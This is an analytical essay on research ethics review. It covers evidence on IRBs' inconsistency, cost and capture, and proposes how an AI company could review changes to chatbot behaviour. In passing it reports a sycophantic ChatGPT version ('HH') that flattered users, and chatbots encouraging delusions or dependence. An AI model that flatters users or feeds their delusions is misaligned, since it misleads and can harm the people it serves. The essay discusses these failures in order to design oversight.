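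Longer consent forms don't seem to improve understanding. Christine Grady and colleagues tested this in a large international HIV trial, where some clinics used the standard form and others used one about a third as long. Roughly four in five people understood the random assignment with either form. Board edits that mostly add sentences probably do more to protect the institution than to inform participants.

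Boards can also miss the most important sentence in a consent form. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial called SUPPORT randomly assigned premature babies at 22 American hospitals to a higher or lower level of oxygen, both within accepted medical guidelines. The doctors wanted to know which level would better prevent an eye disease that can cause blindness. Babies on the lower level had less eye disease, but significantly more of them died.

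OHRP found in 2013 that the consent form approved by the lead hospital's board had failed to describe foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death. The trial improved care, since pediatricians changed their guidelines because of it, but the board had failed in its review of the consent form, and boards give most of their attention to consent forms. OHRP then suspended its enforcement while it worked out how to define "reasonably foreseeable risks". GAO reports that OHRP was still finalizing that guidance in January 2023.

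### One study, many boards

The clearest evidence of inconsistency comes from studies that several hospitals or universities ran together, each with its own board. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of institutional review board practice variation on observational health services research*, submitted one observational study to 43 Veterans Affairs sites and tracked what happened. The study was designed to qualify for expedited review. Dyrbye, Thomas and colleagues (2007) followed a study of medical students' quality of life through six boards. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval in the Implementation of an Improvement Research Study*, tracked the review of a hospital improvement project at 14 sites.

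| Study | Boards | Expedited review | Full board | Other outcomes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues | 43 | 10 | 31 | 1 exempted it, 1 rejected it | 52 to 798 days to approval |
| Dyrbye and colleagues | 6 | 4 | 2 | None | 6 to 115 days in committee |
| Patel and colleagues | 14 | 12 | 2 | None | 14 days to approval on average |

Green and colleagues' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per site. Three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly to change the wording of the consent form. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have made a safe study riskier for participants, and two insisted on them.

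The law professor Christopher Robertson had a similar experience after moving to the University of Arizona. For years, other boards had let him tell prospective study participants how much he would pay them. The new board forbade it as "undue influence". Yet most people would want to know the payment before agreeing to take part, and another university's board might well have objected if he had left it out.

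Some of the delay occurs before a board receives the study. In Patel and colleagues' project, investigators took an average of 45 days to submit the study, about three times as long as the boards took to approve it. Patel and colleagues think unclear definitions and conflicting interpretations of the rules may have held the investigators up. If so, the regulation causes delay even when the board is quick.

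Boards can also waste time when they agree. Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns* describes another study that went to 14 boards. All of them classed it as minimal risk, so 13 of the reviews added little to the first. Laura Petersen, who led the research, asked whether a minimal-risk study needed such a rigorous process.

Newer figures suggest that an ordinary full review takes weeks. GAO cites a study of 263 government, hospital and university boards in 2017 and 2018. Average time to approval ranged from about 25 days at government boards to about 44 days at university boards. Of the few boards that GAO itself questioned, two commercial boards reported taking about three weeks and two institutional boards reported taking about 18 weeks.

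Costs vary as much as speed. In *Research tries to get a handle on IRB costs and variability*, a researcher named Byrne reports that staff at some boards spent a third as much time reviewing studies as the members did, while staff at others spent 12 times as much. Byrne thought it unlikely that boards working so differently were all doing the job well.

*A systematic review of the empirical literature evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covered 43 studies of American boards and found the same kinds of variation in many of them. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, were more cautious about calling the system a burden. They made an exception for research at several sites, where review by several local boards probably does burden researchers, and noted that nobody collects national data on the matter. The worst delays therefore come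 from duplicated reviews, which a company with one board would not have.

### Boards paid by those they review

Commercial boards charge fees to the companies and universities whose research they review. They made up about 2% of the American boards that GAO counted in 2021, but reviewed 48% of research on experimental drugs that year, up from 25% in 2012. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by slowing university research. Two firms owned by private equity investors, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to commercial boards.

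The concern is that a board that turns down too many studies will lose clients to one that doesn't. GAO tested this in 2008 and 2009 with an undercover investigation, which Kutz (2009) described to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. Investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They modeled the device on examples that the FDA says carry significant risk, then sent three real commercial boards a plan to test it on people.

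One board approved the plan unanimously after minor edits and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". It had not checked the company's false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, though a search of a public database would have exposed it. The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. An employee of one called the plan "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest thing they had ever seen on that board.

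GAO also created a fake review board, with a mailbox as its address, and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others inquired. HHS registered the fake board and then accepted the fake company's written promise to follow the federal rules, a step toward federal funding, even though the company had named the fake board as its reviewer.

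ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the board that approved the device as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Coast announced in April 2009 that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

Three boards are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, and GAO chose boards that required little initial paperwork. Two of the three withheld approval, which is the best direct evidence in this literature that review can stop a dangerous study. But a real company could have ignored those two and gone ahead with the third board's approval, so the most lenient board may matter more than the average one when clients can choose among them.

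Some commercial boards have since barred sales staff from meetings and forbidden members to own shares in the company. Federal rules don't require boards to manage conflicts of this kind, and experts told GAO there was little evidence that such safeguards led to more ethical decisions. Others credited private investment with better training and more staff. When GAO's report came out, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) said that the private equity takeover of boards had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight.

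The FDA found serious violations in 7% of its inspections of commercial boards between 2010 and 2021, compared with 4% of inspections overall. This may mean that commercial boards commit serious violations more often, but the FDA doesn't choose which boards to inspect at random.

University boards have conflicts of interest too, because universities get part of their funding from research grants. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic board members in which a quarter of those with a conflict of interest admitted voting on a study that the conflict affected, which the Common Rule forbids.

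### Why the evidence on prevented harm is thin

No one knows how many injuries IRBs have prevented. Neither OHRP nor the FDA has ever assessed how well boards protect people because, according to GAO, they have not worked out how to do it. GAO cites four reviews, including Abbott and Grady's, as evidence that no validated measure exists.

A researcher would ideally compare similar studies with and without review, but the law requires review for nearly all the studies that matter. Serious injuries are also rare, so the comparison would need many studies, just as OpenAI would need many users to detect a rare harm. And because a board is only one of several safeguards, when nobody gets hurt, it may be the investigator, the sponsor or the people monitoring the data who prevented the injuries.

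A board's most valuable effect may leave no record. An investigator who expects colleagues and an outsider to read a plan may drop its worst feature before submitting it, or never write the plan. Counting rejections would miss these cases.

When federal agencies revised the Common Rule, they considered a national database of adverse events in studies. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that such varied reports would support general conclusions. GAO lists other ways to assess boards, including sending outside observers to meetings, surveying participants, and submitting invented studies with known ethical faults. GAO's own undercover test did the last of these on a small scale. A larger test would be fairly easy to run and would at least show whether boards notice danger.

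A consortium based at the University of Pennsylvania is working on better ways to measure boards' effectiveness, work it calls "long overdue". HHS held meetings on the subject in 2023 and 2024 but adopted no new measures. GAO still closed its recommendation as implemented, because HHS had carried out the required consultations.

### Should the law stop requiring IRBs?

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that review boards should be abolished. He says that research rarely hurts people badly and that nobody has shown that boards make it safer, while boards certainly delay, alter and discourage studies. When a treatment arrives late, future patients are harmed, but they don't complain because they don't know they were affected. Schneider also objects that boards apply vague standards and that their decisions can't be appealed to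 an independent body. Without boards, ordinary law and professional discipline would still apply to a researcher who injured or deceived someone.

Simon Whitney, a physician and ethicist, makes many of the same criticisms in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), but wants to reform the boards rather than abolish them. He and Schneider have proposed a way to estimate how many people die because of delays. If a new treatment will save 2,000 people a year and review holds up the decisive trial by three months, about 500 people die because of the delay. The arithmetic is sound, but most trials don't lead to such a treatment, and other preparations may go on while the board reviews the trial. The estimate also leaves out anyone the review protected.

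Critics often cite a project in Michigan, where intensive care units adopted a checklist of simple steps, such as washing hands, to prevent catheter infections. Infections fell by up to two thirds. Researchers at Johns Hopkins measured the results, and the university's board had treated the project as exempt. In 2007 OHRP objected that it needed fuller review, and data collection stopped until the office relented early the next year. The hospitals could have used the same checklist without any review if nobody had studied it, which is Meyer's complaint about experiments in a medical setting. But the local board had let the project go ahead, so the fault lay with the regulator and the definition of research.

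Defenders of IRBs point to what researchers did before IRBs. In 1966 the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher described 22 unethical studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, most of them by respected doctors at leading institutions. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients without telling them what the cells were. Ordinary law and professional discipline already existed and did little to stop these studies, which is a serious problem for Schneider's alternative.

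The Tuskegee study, one of the worst in American history, is a less straightforward example than it seems. In 1969 the CDC convened a panel to decide whether the study should continue, and the panel recommended that it should. This counts against the idea that any review is better than none, and it supports requiring outside and nonscientific members, as Congress and HHS later did.

Boards have not prevented every disaster since. Jesse Gelsinger died at 18 in a gene-transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. Kutz describes a 47-year-old man who died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug in 2002, after 22 days of fever, kidney failure and other symptoms. The drug's warning label listed some of these risks, but the board had not made sure that participants heard about them.

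The case for abolishing review boards is strongest for surveys and other low-risk studies, where even a small delay may do more harm than review could prevent. It is much weaker for trials that could kill someone. Both sides rely on estimates of harm that nobody has been able to check, so the argument depends more on the history before 1974 than it would with better data.

### The 2018 reforms and the regulator since 2025

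The 2018 version of the Common Rule was meant to answer several of these complaints. It exempted more low-risk research and ended yearly review for many studies. Consent forms now have to begin with the key information. Since January 2020, most federally funded studies that span several American institutions have had to use a single board, which should prevent a repeat of Green and colleagues' 43 reviews. The revision also introduced "broad consent", which the Congressional Research Service describes as advance permission to store a person's identifiable data or samples and use them in later studies that the researchers can't yet describe in detail.

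It is unclear whether the reforms have worked. Molly Klote, who directed OHRP until 2025, said that nobody had gathered data on whether the requirements for key information and a single board help. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she also doubted that limited review, the quick privacy check for some exempt studies, was achieving its purpose. The Department of Veterans Affairs, where she previously worked, had found the single-board rule so hard to follow that it granted many waivers. For example, some universities' computer systems did not meet federal security standards, so the department could not send them its data.

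The single-board rule may also send more work to commercial boards, because they have the most experience with studies at many sites. The rule removes duplication, but if the reviewing board makes a mistake, no other board can catch it.

Oversight of the boards was weak even before the recent cuts. OHRP completed an average of seven inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. At that rate, it would need more than two centuries to visit every organization it oversees. It finished its first routine inspection of a commercial board only in 2022, and found violations. In about half of its routine visits to other boards, it found violations in the board's own work.

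The FDA inspected far more boards, about 133 a year. But in 2024 it found that commercial boards had made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection, though they reviewed roughly half of the research it regulates. It now plans to inspect each commercial board at least every five years, according to the updated web page for GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

In spring 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the committee of outside experts that had advised HHS on research ethics since 2003, and laid off Klote. Steinbrook (2025), in *Outrage of the Month*, puts OHRP's remaining staff at about 10, compared with about 40 at full strength. But the office had been below full strength for years. GAO had counted about 21 employees, three or four of whom worked on compliance, so the cuts removed about half its staff.

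Klote fought the decision, but her dismissal took effect on July 18, 2025. She told Defino that she, like the administration, had wanted to deregulate and streamline. Several of her projects stopped or stalled. One was an online tool to help researchers work out whether a project counts as research and whether it is exempt. Another would have paid for a coordinator to test parts of the Common Rule. Agencies can waive elements of the rule for such tests, so they could have compared different kinds of review in randomized trials. Those trials would have begun to provide evidence that both Schneider and the defenders of IRBs lack.

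In December 2025 HHS told GAO that the loss of staff was slowing its efforts to get better data and choose which boards to inspect. The boards' legal duties have not changed, but a university board that approves a bad study is now less likely to hear from federal regulators, and one that is unsure what the rules require has fewer federal staff to ask.

### The same failures inside an AI company

An AI company that set up its own board would avoid some of these problems. One board could review every test the company ran, so no experiment would need approval from 43 boards, and inconsistency between sites would mostly disappear. Different companies' boards might still disagree about the same persona.

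Mission creep would probably also be milder at an AI company that tests chatbots with its own money. Gunsalus and colleagues trace it to the fear of federal penalties, and such a company doesn't face OHRP inspections or the loss of grants. A university board writes long minutes to protect itself from regulators, but lawyers at a company that expects lawsuits may prefer that reviewers not write down their doubts.

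Delays could disrupt chatbot development more than university research. A university can usually wait 44 days to start a three-year study, but a chatbot version could be replaced before a review of that length ended. The delay would usually do less harm to other people, though. Delaying a cancer treatment can cause deaths, while few people suffer if a friendlier chatbot arrives a month late. Delay could do more harm when the change is a repair to a chatbot that encourages delusions.

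Checkbox compliance would be a greater danger in AI review because there would be so many tests. Reviewers who saw dozens of small changes to a chatbot's tone each month would soon want a standard form, and product teams would learn which answers get approved. HH, the sycophantic version of ChatGPT, could easily have passed such a review.

Capture is the failure most likely to be worse at an in-house board. Its only client employs most of its members and earns money from the products they review, whereas a commercial board that loses one client still has others. GAO's figures give some support to this worry. The FDA's most serious findings were most frequent at boards that GAO classed as private, a category separate from commercial and university boards. Inspections of these private boards ended in such findings 10% of the time. The FDA could at least inspect those boards, but no agency is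 responsible for inspecting the review of most experiments on chatbot users.

An AI company would be better placed than a university to find out whether its review board works, because it runs far more experiments on far more people and already records what happens in them. It could slip invented proposals with known faults in among the real ones and count how many of the faults reviewers caught. It could also randomly assign low-risk tests to a quick or full review and compare the complaints and signs of distress that followed. Federal officials have talked about measuring how well boards work since the 1990s but haven't done it, and a company with a few analysts could probably start within months.

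## What would review have to look like inside an AI company?

Review inside an AI company would work best if it covered changes in how a chatbot behaves, whether or not the company ran an experiment first, and little else. The reviewers would also need the power to stop a launch. No AI company is known to have such a system, but people have proposed or tried most of its parts elsewhere.

### Four designs to borrow from

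Calo (2013), in *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, noted that academics need a board's approval for experiments that companies can run freely, but thought university-style review would be wrong for companies, which have to move quickly, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. Calo proposed that a federal agency or the industry commission an equivalent of the Belmont Report for consumer research. Each company that studies consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees with different kinds of training, such as law and engineering.

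The board could fast-track work clearly intended to benefit consumers, but it would look more closely at a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before demanding a refund. Calo called the idea a thought experiment and expected companies to find plenty of ways to game it. But a company with a good enough board might get a "safe harbor" from the FTC, which protects companies from enforcement if they follow agreed rules.

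U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer proposed stricter rules in the *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2019), or DETOUR Act. The bill covered online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period, which would probably include ChatGPT today but few companion apps. A company could not divide users into groups for a behavioral experiment without each user's informed consent, and accepting the terms of service would not count. The company would also have to set up an "independent review board" with authority to approve, change or reject such experiments, and tell the FTC who sat on the board, what they were paid and what conflicts of interest they had.

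Warner and Fischer, with two more sponsors, introduced new versions of the bill in the U.S. Senate in 2021 and 2023. All three bills included the consent requirement and the board, and required companies to tell the public at least every 90 days about experiments meant to increase engagement or sales.

| Bill | Research covered | What participants would learn every 90 days | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
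| 2019 | All behavioral or psychological experiments | Which engagement or sales experiments they had been in | None |
| 2021 | The same | The general purpose of any experiment | Deletion of data collected without proper consent |
| 2023 | Only research designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions | The general purpose of that research | A right to opt out later; nobody under 17 can consent |

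None of them became law. LegiScan's *DETOUR Act* (2023) records no action on the last one except its referral to a committee. AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct.

The 2023 bill's definition would have covered Facebook's emotion experiment, but it would probably have missed most of what AI companies do. A persuasion study aims to change opinions, and OpenAI could have said it designed its test of HH to find the better model, regardless of how the model affected people's feelings. The sponsors' press release, Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Fischer Lead Bipartisan Reintroduction of Legislation to Ban Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’* (2023), still described the bill as covering behavioral experiments in general.

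Stanford University has run an Ethics and Society Review since 2020 for the harms that IRBs leave out. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the process, which considers what AI research might do to society instead of to the people in a study. An AI institute at Stanford withholds grant money until researchers complete the review. They write a statement of the risks and how they will address them, and at least two professors from different fields respond. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organizers began to require a specific plan for reducing it.

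The fourth design comes from medicine. In a pilot that began in December 2025, Utah has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions written by a licensed provider. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. The AI can then renew drugs in that class on its own, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. Fortune (2026) reported at the start that no doctor was required, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* shows that a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request about three months in.

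### Should an experiment or a change in behavior trigger review?

An experiment is the easier trigger to apply because the software that assigns users to versions keeps a record, so a company can hardly deny that a test took place. The DETOUR bills used this trigger, but they would have worsened the problem Meyer identified. A company that wanted to compare two personas would have needed every participant's consent, and its board, unlike an IRB, could not have waived it. The company could have avoided both requirements by picking one persona on a hunch and giving it to everyone, as long as it broke none of the bills' other rules.

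A newer bill has the same gap. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 to 117. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) describes a provision that would stop platforms from doing market or product research on people under 17, unless they use the research solely to improve privacy, security, transparency or safety. This would usefully keep a platform from tuning a feature to teenagers' weaknesses, but the platform could still give teenagers a feature that it had tuned on adults.

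The ban may not reach chatbots, because it comes from a separate bill that covers platforms whose main purpose is sharing users' own content (Congress Docket, *To prohibit market or product-focused research on children and minors*). In August, a Senate committee approved a rival version of another part of the package, and the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

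If a change in behavior triggers review, a company can't avoid it by skipping the A/B test. A board would have reviewed HH before the test and again before the launch. It would also have reviewed GG, the earlier update that was already too flattering. But almost any retraining changes a chatbot's behavior somewhere, and reviewing every change would take all of the board's time.

The company could deal with this by keeping a list of sensitive behaviors, such as flattery, emotional warmth, attempts to prolong a conversation, political persuasion, claims to be human and responses to people in distress. A change would need review if the team intended to affect one of these behaviors, or if tests without users showed that one had shifted by more than a set amount. The second condition is essential because nobody at OpenAI was trying to make HH flatter people. Removing a behavior should also require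 review, since users of companion apps have suffered badly when a company altered or withdrew a companion.

Some experiments would still need review even if they don't change the product. A study of how far a chatbot can move people's views on immigration may change the participants' views even if the company has no plan to release anything. Any study that deceives people would also need review. The best rule is therefore to review every change in a sensitive behavior and every experiment that involves persuasion or deception.

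### Which tests can skip review?

The case against the DETOUR Act is largely that it would require review of tests that don't need it. American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC*, written about the 2019 bill, accepts that people should know when they are subjects of a psychological experiment. But it objects that the bill defined experiments as the study of "overt or observable actions", which covers ordinary A/B testing. Google ran about 7,000 such tests in 2011. Large platforms also make small changes to their algorithms every day to reduce spam, and if they had to report each one, scammers could use the reports to get around the filters.

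The think tank also complains that the bill never defined an "authenticated user". The bill would have covered only a few Facebook services if the term meant people with accounts in the United States, but would have covered newspapers too if it meant any visitor. Critics of social media think every platform manipulates its design to collect data, so the widest reading of a ban on designs that impair "user autonomy" could have made nearly all large websites presumptively illegal.

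Much of this is right. The bill listed minor changes of style, layout or text as harmless, but read closely, this only exempted them from the ban on manipulative design. It did not clearly say that a company could test them without consent or board review. A company with cautious lawyers would have sent everything to the board, and at IRBs that kind of caution has led to slow reviews of low-risk studies.

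The 2023 bill addressed the objection by narrowing the definition to research designed to affect emotions. Both this definition and Calo's fast track for work that benefits consumers depend on what the company intends. Intent is a weak basis for an exemption because product teams nearly always believe they are improving the product, and often they are right. HH, for example, would have qualified for the fast track.

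Exempting tests by what they change would be safer. A company could exempt all changes to page layout, response speed, spam filters and accuracy in math or translation, provided the automatic tests showed no shift in a sensitive behavior. An engineer could fill in the form in a few minutes, and the testing software could check which parts of the product the change affects. Prices and subscription offers would need a separate rule, since a company can use them to exploit people without altering the chatbot's manner.

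### A year of 2,000 tests

The time needed for review would depend almost entirely on the exemptions. Imagine a company that runs 2,000 tests a year. Of these, 1,900 are exempt and take six minutes each to check. Another 90 go to a single reviewer for three hours each. The last 10 go to the full board and take 60 hours each, with six hours for each of seven members and 18 hours for staff. These figures are all assumptions, meant to illustrate how exemptions affect the total.

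Now suppose the board becomes nervous after a bad news story and calls in a tenth of the exempt tests, 190 of them, for full review.

| Route | Hours per test | Tests as planned | Hours | Tests after mission creep | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 0.1 | 1,900 | 190 | 1,710 | 171 |
| One reviewer | 3 | 90 | 270 | 90 | 270 |
| Full board | 60 | 10 | 600 | 200 | 12,000 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 1,060 | 2,000 | 12,441 |

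The planned workload is a little over half of one full-time job, and the second is about seven. The total rises nearly twelvefold even though nine in ten of the exempt tests stay exempt. Even at Google's 7,000 tests a year, the original proportions would require only about 3,700 hours.

A company probably would not pay for seven jobs' worth of review. If it kept the budget at 1,060 hours, the exempt and single-reviewer tests would leave the board 619 hours for its 200 cases, or about three hours each. The ten tests that needed 60 hours each would get three, and the members would probably spend part of that time filling in forms. Mission creep would have made users less safe, even though the board reviewed 20 times as many tests.

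The nervous board could find out with less work whether teams are misusing the exemptions by checking a random 10% of exempt tests afterwards, as Utah's reviewers will do with prescriptions. If one reviewer spent three hours on each of the 190 tests, the check would add 570 hours and bring the total to 1,630. If teams had wrongly exempted 19 tests, or 1% of the exempt tests, the sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Every team would also know that the board might check its form.

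Probably few tests need the full 60 hours. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Full reviews of all five would have taken 300 hours on these assumptions, half of the time set aside for the ten largest cases, which would have left room for a new companion feature or a persuasion study. OpenAI has updated its models more often since then, but even monthly updates would take only 720 hours a year. The board would review only the one or two candidate versions that the company wants to try on real users.

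### Who sits on the board, and who pays?

Calo wanted a committee of employees because they know the model, can see confidential work and are available at short notice. But employees also want the company to do well, and a reviewer may later work for the manager whose launch they delayed. Stanford has a small version of the same problem, since its panelists review their colleagues. Its panelists write their first comments anonymously and the panel's chairs handle the conversation from then on, an arrangement a company could easily copy.

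Outsiders know less and take longer to review a proposal, but they have less to lose by rejecting it. A board of seven might include two employees who understand model behavior and do not report to the product's managers, a statistician, a clinician, a privacy lawyer, and two people with no tie to the company, one of them an ordinary user. The Common Rule requires only one outside member, whom the rest of the board can outvote. A company board would be more independent if every approval required at least one outsider's vote.

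The DETOUR bills called the board independent but let the company appoint it, and they left the FTC to write rules against undue influence. If the company pays outside members, it should pay them a fixed fee for a fixed term, so that it can't reward approvals or dismiss someone over a vote.

The first two DETOUR bills would have let companies form a joint professional body to write rules for the industry and discipline members who broke them. At least one director would have had to represent users and take no money from any large online company. The FTC could not have acted against a company that had relied in good faith on the body's guidance. The sponsors dropped the idea in 2023. A body of this kind could also employ reviewers, pay them from a common fund, and send them to each company in turn, so that no reviewer depended on a single client. Rival AI companies would worry about their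 secrets, though, and one user representative could do little if the members wanted lenient rules.

### Should the board be able to block a launch?

Stanford's review panel is the best evidence for a board that mostly gives advice. In its first year, the panel considered 41 grant proposals. It asked the researchers behind all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported every project. The institute that awards the money can overrule the panel.

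One of the large projects was an AI tutor. The panel warned that a tutor trained to keep students engaged over the long term might learn to focus on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those likely to drop out. The researchers promised to work with specialists in educational equity. The same warning would apply to an AI company that rewards a model for return visits.

Another team wanted to build a sensor that measures stress at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. The researchers addressed data protection but not what would happen once someone sold the technology. The panel accepted a promise to explain the privacy features in every paper. A panel that had more power, or was more willing to argue, might have asked for more.

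Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to go through it again. Bernstein and colleagues warn that some people had applied for the grant because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive. The process has continued, and by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024).

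Advice works there partly because the money isn't released until the conversation is over. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could withhold another scarce resource, such as permission to hire. For an AI company, access to users is a better choice. The software that runs A/B tests and releases could block sensitive changes that lack the board's approval code, so review wouldn't depend on anyone remembering to ask for it.

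Teams may talk more openly to a board that can't block their work, and such a board leaves managers clearly responsible for what they launch. But a product manager with a popular new persona has a much stronger reason to fight the panel than a Stanford professor with a new grant. OpenAI launched HH despite its own testers' doubts, and the Zurich researchers did not follow their ethics committee's advice.

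A veto is therefore the better choice for the few changes that reach the full board, and it has to cover the launch as well as the test. The company could be allowed to appeal to a second panel, which would address Schneider's complaint that nobody can appeal an IRB's decision. If a company refuses to grant a veto, the next best option is to let only the chief executive overrule the board, in writing, and to publish the reasons.

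### How fast, and with what checks afterwards?

University boards take 44 days on average, which is too long for a chatbot company. Exempt tests could start the same day, after a six-minute check. A single reviewer could answer within two working days, and the full board could answer within ten if the company kept a meeting slot open every week. A team should always be free to restore an earlier version that the board has approved, so that it doesn't have to wait for a meeting after finding a dangerous fault.

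The rules should also settle what happens when the board misses its deadline. The EU treats a regulator's silence as consent for some real-world tests. This encourages reviewers to respond on time, but a company could exploit it by flooding the board with proposals. A missed deadline could count as approval for small tests but should count as refusal for the ten largest.

Utah's pilot adds the idea that scrutiny can fall as evidence builds up. Its limits are easy to calculate. If a doctor finds no mistakes in the first 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing 250 correct renewals in a row:

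$$(1-0.012)^{250} \approx 0.05$$

To be equally sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the doctor would have to check about 30,000 renewals without finding a mistake. The first stage can therefore catch an AI that is often wrong, but not one that makes rare but severe mistakes. Utah relies on other protections against those. The AI may not handle controlled drugs or change a treatment, and the state receives monthly reports that include cases where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed.

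The early results were reassuring but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents, and the reported disagreements carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers did find that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The office also admitted it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had left most of those measurements to later phases. Bressman (2026) called the pilot a "flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* and urged wariness, even though the step may look modest.

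Staged permission would suit small, frequent changes to a chatbot. If a team adjusts the tone of reminders, a reviewer might check every change at first, then one in ten after 50 changes without a serious fault, and every change again if a serious fault occurs. This would not suit major updates, because a company that releases five a year would need ten years to reach 50. Major updates also differ too much for one success to be good evidence about the next.

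Nobody can tell from one conversation whether a user will be dependent on the chatbot in a month, whereas a doctor can usually tell at once whether a prescription renewal is a mistake. Before the board lets a new persona reach more people, it should therefore consider how long the first users have had it as well as how many there are.

The board would also have to review its past decisions. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that approval in advance has become a box-ticking exercise and that later review should complement it. A company board could reopen each of its ten large cases after three months and compare what the team predicted with what happened to users. It would learn which teams tend to be too optimistic and whether the conditions it set had made any difference.

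### What should the company publish?

Companies' ethics committees tend to be secretive about how they work, according to a report summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The DETOUR bills' 90-day disclosures would have helped without spoiling most experiments, since a company could report them after they ended. But 90 days is too long a wait to protect anyone during a test. OpenAI, for example, released and withdrew HH in less than a week.

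The last two bills also required too little detail. Companies had to tell participants only the "general purpose" of an experiment, and a company could describe almost any test as an attempt to improve its service. For each change that went to the full board, a useful public register would list what the company varied, how many people were involved and for how long, what the board decided, and whether the company launched the change. For the other tests, totals would be enough. The company could withhold details of spam filters and security measures, which would address the American Action Forum's strongest objection to disclosure.

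Companies will object that rivals could learn about their work from the register. Publishing entries a few months late would remove most of the advantage to rivals because the industry moves so fast. Companies may also fear that plaintiffs' lawyers will read the register, but that is a better argument for Calo's safe harbor than for secrecy. Under a safe harbor, a company that reported honestly and followed its board's conditions could get some protection from regulators.

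### Would something else work better?

Prospective review is one way to control what companies do to their users. Another is for courts to make companies pay for harm afterwards. Liability has advantages because it applies to launches as well as experiments, delays neither, and leaves decisions to the people who know the product best. Congress seems to want to keep it available. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), the bill would preserve state laws on injuries and defective products.

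Liability is much weaker against harms that also occur without the chatbot. In the earlier example, a persona raises the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.10%. Of every ten users with such signs, seven would have had them anyway. A plaintiff generally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury, and here the chance is only 30% for any one of these users. A transcript in which the chatbot encourages a delusion could make an individual's case far stronger, but many of those harmed would have no such transcript. People are also unlikely to sue over becoming slightly lonelier, even if it happens to millions of them.

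Outside audits are better at finding these patterns because auditors can look at all users at once. The KIDS Act would require platforms to have yearly child safety audits, according to the *KIDS Act One Pager* from Rep. Brett Guthrie's office. A yearly audit would come months too late for a persona as short-lived as HH. Auditors would be more useful for checking the board itself, confirming that the right tests reached it and that the company obeyed its decisions. Auditors, too, usually depend on the company for their fees.

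Approval by a regulator before launch would be the most independent option. Utah shows that a state can do this without years of preparation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, the state waived its laws on professional licensing and prescribing so that Doctronic's pilot could go ahead. Doctronic needed the waiver, which gave Utah an unusual power to set conditions. But a company that wants to make its chatbot more affectionate needs no waiver. A legislature would first have to forbid such a change without approval, and a US law requiring officials to approve how a chatbot talks would probably face a First Amendment challenge. The regulator would also need staff who could keep up with monthly updates.

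The last alternative is to publish rules for behavior and punish companies that break them. The European Commission chose this approach in November 2026, when it proposed a Digital Fairness Act. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the act would ban dark patterns and regulate addictive design features, but parts of the text need clarifying or improving. The Commission estimates that its measures could save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) welcomes the new bans but argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

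Rules work well for practices that are easy to recognize and hard to defend. A legislature can forbid AI companions from using guilt to stop someone from leaving, and then no committee has to review the practice again. The KIDS Act takes this approach by barring chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals when talking to minors. Such rules cover product launches as well as experiments.

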